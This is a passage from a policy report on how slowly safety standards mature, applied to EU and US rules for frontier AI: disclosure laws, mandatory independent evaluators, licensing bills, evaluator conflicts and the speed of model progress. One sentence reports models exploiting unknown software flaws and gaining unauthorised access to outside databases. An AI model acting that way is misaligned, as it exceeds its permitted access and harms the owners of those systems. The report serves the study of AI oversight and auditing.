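In an open letter to EU leaders, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the Commission to follow its questions with its own evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. The letter points to a weakness in the rules for frontier models, whose most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including reports of computing use and evaluation results.

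Whether that happens will depend partly on money and staff. Under the Omnibus regulation, the Commission is to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the office also becomes responsible for more AI systems. The office can ask what happened in an incident, and whether the developer followed its own framework, without much agreement on test methods. A case about whether a developer's evaluations were state of the art would be a harder test of the code, because the office would need experts who could defend its view of the best method against the developer's specialists.

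### The three durations

The table below measures the time taken for the high-risk standards from the Commission's request, because that request started the standards work for the AI Act. Measuring from the creation of JTC 21 would add nearly two years to the time to the first standard.

| | Time to first standard | Time to binding use | Time to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk standards (EN 18286) | May 2023 to July 2026: just over 3 years | July 2026 to December 2027: nearly 17 months, if the date holds | Not reached |
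| Code of practice | September 2024 to July 2025: just over 9 months | July 2025 to August 2026: nearly 13 months | Not reached; it sets no test |

The code has a weaker role in binding law than a cited standard does, because the Commission enforces the Act and not the code. Following a cited standard shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a company's compliance has to show what is wrong. Codes of practice do not give developers that protection. The Omnibus regulation removed the Commission's power to approve them through a formal legal act, on the ground that their legal effect is limited. A frontier developer can therefore follow the code as it understands it, and the AI Office can still judge its evaluations inadequate.

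## The United States: disclosure laws, voluntary tests and bills on outside evaluators

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so the binding American rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish how they will manage catastrophic risks. The federal government tests models under an officially voluntary programme. Bills in Massachusetts and in Congress would make outside assessment compulsory. A disclosure law can work without an agreed test, but the sponsors of the assessment bills have had to decide who will choose the tests and what happens if there are no agreed tests.

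### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, when they consider a model dangerous and what they do about it. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents.

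The law lets developers choose their own tests. A developer must explain in its framework how it takes account of official standards and industry best practices, but it decides which ones to use and how. It must then follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. For example, a developer that releases a model without running a virology test breaks the law only if it had promised to run that test before every release.

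Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states but later said that it "does a little, not enough". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which quotes that remark, points out that officials have no systematic way to check whether companies comply and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law gets companies to disclose what they intend to do, whereas catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. It notes that SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits, banned some releases and created a regulatory board.

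After a year, SB 53's clearest result is that other states have copied it. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credits it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. The report also finds that several once-hypothetical dangers have now been documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. But California still has to settle basic questions, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The report urges the state to expand its pool of evaluators and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The emergency services office is not due to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027, so outsiders have had little official evidence for judging the law.

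New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. It also makes large developers register with the state and help pay for its oversight. Illinois copied those requirements in SB 315 and added the annual independent audits that begin in 2028. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies the audits as the main difference from the other two states' laws.

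The Illinois audits check whether a company has followed its own framework, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. An auditor can use records and interviews to confirm that a company ran the biology tests it promised, without knowing whether those tests are any good. The audits could therefore start without a standard for the tests themselves, but a company with a weak framework could also pass easily. The CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws.

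California has since started to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws from this year. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, and officials must publish the approval criteria by 1 May 2027. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court may consider the audit, but passing it does not settle the case. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and to follow rules on independence and reporting. On 18 September Newsom ordered agencies to speed up this work and to recommend by mid-November whether verification should become mandatory.

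### Federal tests with unpublished criteria

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, created the federal government's voluntary programme for testing frontier models. The administration finalised the programme's framework in August but withheld the text and the metrics.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the programme is already more than voluntary. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) reports that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Dean Ball, who wants lighter regulation than ARI does, has made a similar complaint.

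There are good reasons to keep parts of a safety test secret. Detailed questions about biological weapons might help someone build one, and a developer that had seen the questions could train its model to answer them. Anthropic's RNA task is more convincing because its sequences are unpublished. But examiners can keep the questions secret and still publish what the test covers and the pass mark. Learner drivers, for example, aren't told the route of their driving test in advance, but they know which skills the examiner will check and how many mistakes mean failure.

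The administration has also withheld what the tests cover and the score needed to pass, so the framework cannot become a mature standard in its present form. Other laboratories cannot repeat a result without the procedure. Researchers cannot check whether models that pass cause less harm after release, and only a small group can learn to run the tests. By contrast, cryptographers came to trust the encryption standard AES through public attempts to break it.

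Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge a decision. The drug companies that overturned the FDA's first criteria for clinical studies in 1970 could read the criteria they were challenging. An AI developer that has agreed to voluntary tests but does not know what the testers were looking for would have much less on which to base a legal challenge.

One defence of the closed tests is that officials are learning by doing and will publish later. The FAA plans to turn its issue papers with individual companies into general guidance, and if the administration did the same, the tests could be the first stage of a good standard. The order and the framework were about two months apart, faster than any first standard in aviation, medicine or cybersecurity. But the time to first standard runs until publication, so here it has not yet ended.

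### The Massachusetts Senate's provision

Massachusetts may become the first state to require outsiders to test the models themselves. The state Senate passed the requirement on 24 July 2026 as part of a $575 million economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House version, which passed by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, had no rules on frontier AI.

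Six legislators have been negotiating a joint text since 30 July. One of them, Senator Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI provisions. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the talks were still stuck on 3 December and that one leading negotiator doubted they could finish all 12 bills then in conference. The session ends on 5 January 2027, and unfinished bills do not carry over. The provision could therefore fail because of a dispute over housing or taxes.

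The detailed wording is in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Michael Rush offered the day before the vote. It would require an annual audit like the one in Illinois. Separately, each large developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator to examine its models for every type of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. Evaluators would also judge the developer's latest risk report, including the quality of its reasoning and whether its redactions were appropriate. They would have to publish their own findings and identify any of the developer's claims they dispute.

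Under the amendment, each evaluator would choose a test method and describe it. The amendment does not direct anyone to write a standard for the tests. The attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications, explore licensing and help new evaluators with funding. The attorney general could also rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and their record of finding real problems.

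Evaluations would start before most of this was ready. The duty begins on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. If the act took effect in January, a company that already qualified might need its first evaluation by about May. The risk report that the evaluator must review might not be due until July, and the standards for evaluators might not be due until January 2028.

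This is less reckless than it sounds, because an evaluator's disagreement would not block a release. A poor evaluation would mislead the public, but other experts could read its method and criticise it. The main danger is that, during the first year, people would trust a reassuring report from an unqualified evaluator more than they should.

AI companies are divided. Anthropic supports the Massachusetts text, as do the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI told legislators it would prefer annual audits like those in Illinois. Two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), wrote to oppose the AI section. Anthropic's support is unsurprising, since the amendment closely resembles the legislative framework the company published in June.

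### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, H.R. 9925, has six sponsors, three from each party, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It has not become law.

The bill would require two kinds of outside assessment. A "large" developer is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years. Starting a year after enactment, it would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework. A "very large" developer has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period. It would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

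The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines what counts as "good enough". The developer must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. Drug regulators make a similar judgement, but they compare measured benefits and side effects in patients with a particular disease. A verifier would have to compare the value of a general-purpose model with a small and disputed chance of mass casualties, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

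Under the bill, each organisation that wants a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, rather than use a common test, and explain how it would keep them up to date. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would approve or reject each plan. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for assessments and rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest. Expert panels could advise on particular risks. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if a model it had verified proved not to be safe enough and the verifier had not warned about the problem.

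Supporters consider this flexibility the bill's greatest strength. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the sponsors for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into the statute. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods while the legal goal stays the same. These arguments are reasonable, because a fixed test of AI research skills from 2025 would already be useless for the best models. But before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find every part of an applicant's plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses are acceptably safe. This is hard to establish when nobody has shown that the methods are linked to safety.

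Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first such verifier then received a licence in January 2028, the developers would have until January 2029 to hire one.

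Unlike the Commission's 2025 plan for the EU's high-risk duties, the FRONTIER Act has no fixed final date for verification, so an Under Secretary who opposed the scheme could delay it indefinitely by rejecting applicants. The countdown to verification could also start too early, because a single licensed firm with room for one client would trigger it for every very large developer, even if the firm could not serve them all.

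The 180-day deadline for the rules is also short, because the Under Secretary would have to publish proposals, accept comments and respond to them. The FDA did this in less than three months in 1970, but it was writing down principles of clinical trials that the industry barely disputed.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict it without waiting for verifiers or a published test. But if the department had already published relevant methods, it would first have to apply them and include the results in its written finding. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could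 then go to court.

This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If ARI is right about what the administration now does informally, the bill would replace unpublished criteria with written reasons that a judge could examine.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, and two proposals from Anthropic

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the government to run the tests. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would design the tests, some of them classified, and bring in independent assessors where feasible. Within 360 days it would have to recommend to Congress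 a permanent system of oversight.

The bill makes participation compulsory but sets no passing score. The department could therefore begin with crude tests and use the results to develop better ones. Until Congress acted on the department's recommendations, a developer could fully cooperate, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway.

| Proposal | Who chooses the tests | First deadline | Who approves the assessors | If no test standard is ready |
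|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts amendment | Each evaluator | 1 year, for evaluators' qualifications only | Attorney general sets qualifications and explores licensing | Evaluations begin anyway |
| FRONTIER Act: audits of large developers | The developer, in its own framework | 180 days, for minimum framework requirements | Nobody; the developer must pick a competent auditor | Audits begin a year after enactment |
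| FRONTIER Act: verification of very large developers | Each verifier, with the Under Secretary's approval | 180 days, for licensing rules and minimum requirements | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | No duty until a year after the first suitable licence |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | 90 days, to set up the programme | Department of Energy | Developers must take part, but no pass mark applies |

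Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licensing, audits could begin sooner, but nobody would have checked the auditors' competence first. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

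*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a more demanding outline in November, with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

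Embedded evaluators could find things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as a powerful model that a company uses only internally. They could also start before anyone had agreed on a standard test, since much of their value would come from reading documents and asking questions. But two evaluators in different companies might look for different things, which would make their conclusions hard to compare. Working closely with a company could also make an evaluator reluctant to criticise it. In aviation, the FAA relied on Boeing employees to review much of the 737 MAX.

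Amodei expects competition to spread good practice even without a law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies soon take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this useful but warns that some candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. Mowshowitz also considers the best current practice "woefully inadequate". If so, a law requiring auditors to follow best practice would spread inadequate methods.

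### Too few evaluators, paid by the companies they examine

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that legislators are still learning what AI evaluators do and what the pitfalls are. The most immediate problem is the supply of evaluators. An evaluation every 120 days means about three a year for each company, so five companies would need about fifteen. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a moderately thorough audit takes months, so an evaluator might barely finish one before the next was due. By that paper's estimates, three limited audits a year would cost a company roughly $1 million to $2 million, so the shortage is mainly of people rather than money.

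The Massachusetts amendment would let a company divide the work among several specialists, so a biosecurity laboratory would not also need experts in hacking. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could subcontract in the same way but would remain responsible for the whole assessment. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand. These measures would make better use of the available experts, but training more of them takes longer.

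The small number of experts also makes independence harder to guarantee. Since working on the Carnegie report on SB 53, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the California emergency services office. None of these moves is improper, and people who have worked on several sides may understand the subject better. A rule that excluded everyone with recent ties to a developer could exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

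Payment is another source of conflict, because in most of these proposals the developer chooses and pays its assessor. The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessments to involve fewer conflicts of interest than a company's internal reviews, but an assessor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The Massachusetts amendment and the FRONTIER Act's rules for compliance audits both forbid developers from tying payment to the findings. In Massachusetts, evaluators would also have to tell the attorney general how they are funded and what other work they do for the company. Public or pooled funding could eventually replace the developer's fee, but the legislature would have to provide or arrange the money.

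The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of losing a licence. It protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small firms would accept the work, since a single claim could exceed $1 billion. But the immunity removes a strong reason to be careful, and the government would have to notice poor work before it could revoke a licence. LawAI's proposal for mandatory insurance would instead make the organisation that judges the risk pay if it is wrong.

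Critics also worry about capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint and found that it set out the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, risk thresholds or assessors. Developers would benefit from such an override immediately, while the federal tests might take years to arrive.

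Excluding the companies is difficult because their engineers understand the models best. A better protection is to let outsiders see and challenge what the companies propose. The FRONTIER Act requires public comment on its rules and the publication of redacted assessment reports. But it exempts the government's copies of the reports and supporting material from freedom of information requests, so researchers could not use those requests to get the details they would need to check a verifier's work.

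### One federal rule or many state rules

OpenAI warned Massachusetts legislators against "fragmented oversight" across the country. Companies can reasonably object to paying several auditors to answer the same question in slightly different ways. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from requiring developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

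Anthropic argued in June that any federal override should be "surgical", leaving states free to act outside the safety functions that a federal law covers (Amodei). By November Amodei had gone further, writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas. Amodei also opposed weakening companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but would accept an override limited to the specific matters that a federal law already covers.

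The case for keeping state laws is stronger while the methods are unsettled. California and Illinois have enacted different arrangements for outside audits, and Massachusetts may add a third. Once these are running, Congress could learn which arrangements find real problems, though this would be harder if the states collected evidence in forms that can't be compared. Ending the state duties on the day the FRONTIER Act became law could also leave developers without either set of duties for a year, because the Act's framework and audit duties would begin a year after enactment.

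## What made standards fast or slow, and whether AI is comparable

The table below compares the cases. As before, a standard counts as mature only once it has all four marks, including a demonstrated link to safety in use.

| Case | Time to first standard | Time to binding use | Time to maturity | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification (US) | 7 months | Immediate | 43 years (32 if 1958 counts) | Law |
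| Flight software (DO-178) | 20 months | Under a year | 11 years | Standard |
| Machine learning in aircraft | 7 years, unfinished | Not begun | Not begun | Both still in draft |
| Evidence that medicines work (US) | 7½ years | Immediate | 26 years | Law |
| Secure computer products | About 4 years | 4 years | Not reached (16 years if the Common Criteria count) | Standard |
| AES encryption | Just under 5 years | 6 months | On publication | Standard |
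| Post-quantum encryption | 7 years 8 months | About 2½ years | Arguably on publication | Standard |
| Cybersecurity Framework | 1 year | 3 years 3 months | Not reached; it sets no test | Standard |
| EU standards for high-risk AI | Just over 3 years | Nearly 17 months, if the date holds | Not reached | Law |
| EU code of practice | Just over 9 months | Nearly 13 months | Not reached; it sets no test | Law |
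| US guidance on testing frontier AI | 27 months to a draft | Voluntary | Not reached | State laws |

Nine of the eleven cases have produced a first standard, in a median time of just over three years. Only five have produced a mature standard, two of them for encryption. Outside encryption, the fastest took eleven years to mature.

Whether the law or the standard comes first makes little difference to speed. The first standard took between seven months and seven and a half years when the law came first, and between one year and nearly eight when the standard came first. The order matters more for what happens in the meantime. After the 1962 drug law, officials had to judge each new medicine without a published rule. With the Orange Book, the standard came first, and few computer companies volunteered for evaluations until the government required them.

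### Why some first standards came quickly

Committees work faster when they can write down what good practitioners already do. This helps explain why DO-178 took 20 months and the Cybersecurity Framework took a year. Two of the slowest cases, post-quantum encryption and machine learning in aircraft, needed new methods. Medicine is the main counterexample. Randomised trials were 14 years old when Congress passed the 1962 law, and the drug industry barely disputed the principles, but the FDA still took seven and a half years to issue a valid regulation.

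Drafters can also save time by leaving out the hardest part, which is setting a test that a product could fail. Two of the four quickest documents, the EU code of practice and the Cybersecurity Framework, contain no such test.

The size of the drafting group explains less about speed than the European cases suggest. The chairs of the code of practice could settle the text themselves, while JTC 21 needs consensus. But a committee of government and industry experts wrote DO-178 in 20 months, and the FDA had no committee to satisfy when it wrote its drug regulation. A small group may also postpone some of the work. The Orange Book used vocabulary that its drafting group understood, but evaluators then spent years arguing about what the words meant.

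Legal deadlines worked best when one body controlled the text. NIST published its framework on the day it was due, and the chairs delivered the code of practice ten weeks late. CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the high-risk standards, because setting a deadline doesn't resolve disagreements among national bodies or the research problem of how to measure robustness.

Disasters sped up laws more than standards. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and the thalidomide birth defects helped two drug bills pass Congress, but the seven-and-a-half-year wait for standards began after the second bill passed. DO-178, AES and the post-quantum standards all appeared without a comparable disaster.

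The effect of public money is hard to judge because the histories rarely include the full cost of a standard. Money clearly helps when experts' time is scarce, as when the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review old drugs. But the two encryption competitions, also run by American public bodies, took about five and eight years because cryptographers needed time to attack the candidates.

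### What helped standards mature

Narrow scope and a measurable outcome explain the last of the three durations better than the first. AES is a single algorithm, and an attack either recovers the key or does not. The Common Criteria cover products as different as firewalls and operating systems, and nobody has shown that certified products resist attack better than uncertified ones. In medicine, researchers had good evidence on blood-pressure drugs years before they had it on angina pills.

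Aircraft certification does not fit this explanation well. Plane crashes are easy to observe, yet certification took 43 years to mature. Crashes were rare and had many causes, so each investigation led to fixes in only part of the system. Flight software does not fit well either. Its standard matured in eleven years, helped by process rules and a long safety record, even though no test can measure the failure rate that matters.

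Frontier AI has both advantages in cybersecurity but neither for biological weapons, and developers have no long record of safe use to make up for their absence. If the pattern holds, tests for different dangers will mature at very different times, so a single legal deadline will come too early for some and too late for others.

### The problem with famous examples

Aviation and medicine are popular comparisons partly because their standards eventually worked. An abandoned standard has no publication date, so it is easily left out of a table like the one above. The nine completed cases probably make standards look quicker and more dependable than they usually are. Including the Orange Book and the unfinished work on machine learning reduces this bias but does not remove it, because the eleven well-documented cases are not a random sample. The cases are also not independent, since DO-178 could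 rely on an aviation regulator that had existed for decades.

One remedy is to choose comparisons that share specific features with AI, rather than the best-known ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) identifies four features of AI risk: it changes quickly, often involves an adversary, takes many forms, and falls on society as well as on the company responsible. The commentary says no other single field combines all four, so it recommends a different model for each: finance for speed, cybersecurity for adversaries, the risk management of large companies for variety, and environmental assessment for harm to society. It calls nuclear power a poor guide because reactor technology changes slowly.

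The practices it recommends are sensible, but most concern management. In banks, for example, one person is responsible for each type of risk, and these people meet regularly as a committee. AI companies could adopt that arrangement within months, but it would not provide the missing test methods.

Of the cases in the table, secure computer products share the most features with frontier AI. They changed quickly, had determined attackers and did many different things. That is discouraging, because after four decades no one has yet shown a link between their standard and safety. The comparison is inexact, though, because many Orange Book evaluators spent their time on design documents, while AI testers spend much of theirs trying to make a model misbehave.

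### How quickly the models are changing

Frontier models already change much faster than drugs or airliners, and the pace seems to be rising. The most detailed public estimate comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

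The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

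Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

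At twice the old pace, models would change as much during a three-year drafting process as they used to in six years. At 1.4 times the old pace, they would change as much as they used to in a little over four years. Forecasts made at the start of the process may also be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

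Another measure, pretraining loss, suggests a much sharper change. Developers train a model to predict text before they train it to answer questions or write code, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, using part of its own code as the unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

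That jump may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim to have proved it. Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this difference: models vary in how well they use longer outputs.

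Published estimates of AI's acceleration therefore range from almost nothing to sevenfold, depending on what researchers measure. Even if the low estimates are right, the pace of progress is a problem for a standard that names particular test questions, because such tests were already becoming too easy for models before the acceleration. The pace matters less for rules about how to conduct a test, such as the requirement to give a model enough time and tools to show its full ability.

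### What might make AI standards quicker

In the 1960s the FDA had thousands of older drug approvals to review, whereas frontier AI has so few major developers that a regulator could meet them all in a week. The regulator could agree on evidence with one company at a time, as the FAA does in its issue papers, and turn the common points into a general standard. But these companies also employ most of the experts, so the regulator would have few independent people to tell it when a company's proposal was too weak.

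AI can also do some of the assurance work itself. The best example is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software has a stated property. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse.

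The project started from "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can run for years without trying the one input that causes a failure. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software turned these tests into mathematical statements, and Claude had to prove that the program would not fail on any input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

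Such work used to take people far longer. The best-known example is the verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. The comparison somewhat favors Claude, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while most of the new proofs rule out only memory errors. But Claude covered 123 libraries in one project.

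Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that nobody needs to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a small, separately verified program checks each step and rejects any invalid proof, and the model then has to try again. The weak point is the specification, the statement that the model has to prove, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is of little use to a regulator. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to examine a benchmark for verified programming and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The benchmark's creators had accepted all of them.

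The same difficulty prevents anyone from proving that a frontier model is safe. It is possible to prove that a program never writes outside its own memory because that property has an exact meaning and the code determines what happens for every input. A neural network's calculations are just as exact, but nobody knows how to define "help" in terms of them, as a proof that "this model will not help anyone make a weapon" would require. Whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows, which other answers the reader has collected, and what happens later in a laboratory. Faster proofs therefore would not replace Anthropic's RNA task or its exercises with biologists.

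Proofs could still help with the software around a model. Proving that nobody can secretly alter a company's computing records would remove one obstacle to the upper assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In aviation, DO-178 already lets developers replace some tests with proofs, so cheaper proofs would fit into an existing standard.

Developers also use models to run and grade safety tests, which saves time but needs more caution. A model and a closely related grader may make the same mistakes, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, and there is no proof checker to catch those mistakes.

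### Fitting slow standards to fast models

Even with this help, a standard will probably take longer to mature than a model takes to become obsolete. People have proposed several ways to cope with this.

#### Findings that expire

The simplest way to keep an assessment current is to give it an expiry date, as the Massachusetts amendment in effect does by requiring a new one every 120 days. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more precise version, in which auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and the finding lapses automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, an auditor might find that a model cannot attack a well-defended network with a given set of tools and computing budget. That finding would lapse if the developer retrained the model or gave users better tools. Auditors would still review things that change slowly, such as company governance, at longer intervals,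 and would use automated checks for parts of the system that change every day.

One objection is that findings would lapse faster than the few available auditors could replace them. The paper warns that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The reply is that computers can repeat many of the checks, so auditors can focus on important changes. That is convincing for cyber tests but less so for biology, where repeating an exercise may require the same scarce experts for another 16 hours. A law would therefore have to specify what a developer may do after a finding lapses. If the developer had to withdraw the model, both sides would be under pressure to ignore small changes.

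#### Standards an agency can update

Legislators can also put the goal in the statute and let an agency write and revise the technical rules. An agency can move faster than the slow political institutions Amodei describes in his June essay. The FDA replaced its first drug regulation within four months of losing in court, without a new law.

An agency may also have the power to write a rule and not use it, as happened at the FDA for nearly seven years before that. A statute can reduce this problem by setting a date for the first rule and requiring the agency to review it every year and explain why if it leaves the text unchanged. The experience of NIST and CEN-CENELEC suggests that such a deadline is more likely to work for an agency that can decide the text itself than for a committee that needs consensus. A deadline would not supply a method that researchers had yet to invent, and the agency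 might meet the deadline with a vague rule.

#### A supervised private standard-setter

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a third arrangement, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, turned out to have approved misleading accounts. The board is a private non-profit that writes standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, must approve its standards. The AI version would also need government approval for its standards, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and co-authors hope that a private body could adapt as quickly as the companies its auditors examine.

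In April 2003, less than a year after the law passed, the financial board adopted the accounting profession's existing audit standards on an interim basis and began to revise them. An AI board could not start this way, because auditors of frontier AI have no comparable set of standards to adopt. But some of the rules do not depend on AI. A new board could immediately require auditors to disclose who pays them, keep records that an inspector can check, and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. It could also provisionally approve the better cyber tests and leave biology tests until the methods improve. That would be a useful start, although the board would begin with standards for auditors' conduct and could offer much less on whether a model is safe.

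#### Slowing the models down

The other option is to change the speed of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed this in September, three months after calling for mandatory testing. Amodei wants companies to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but does not propose a halt to training. The plan has three steps:

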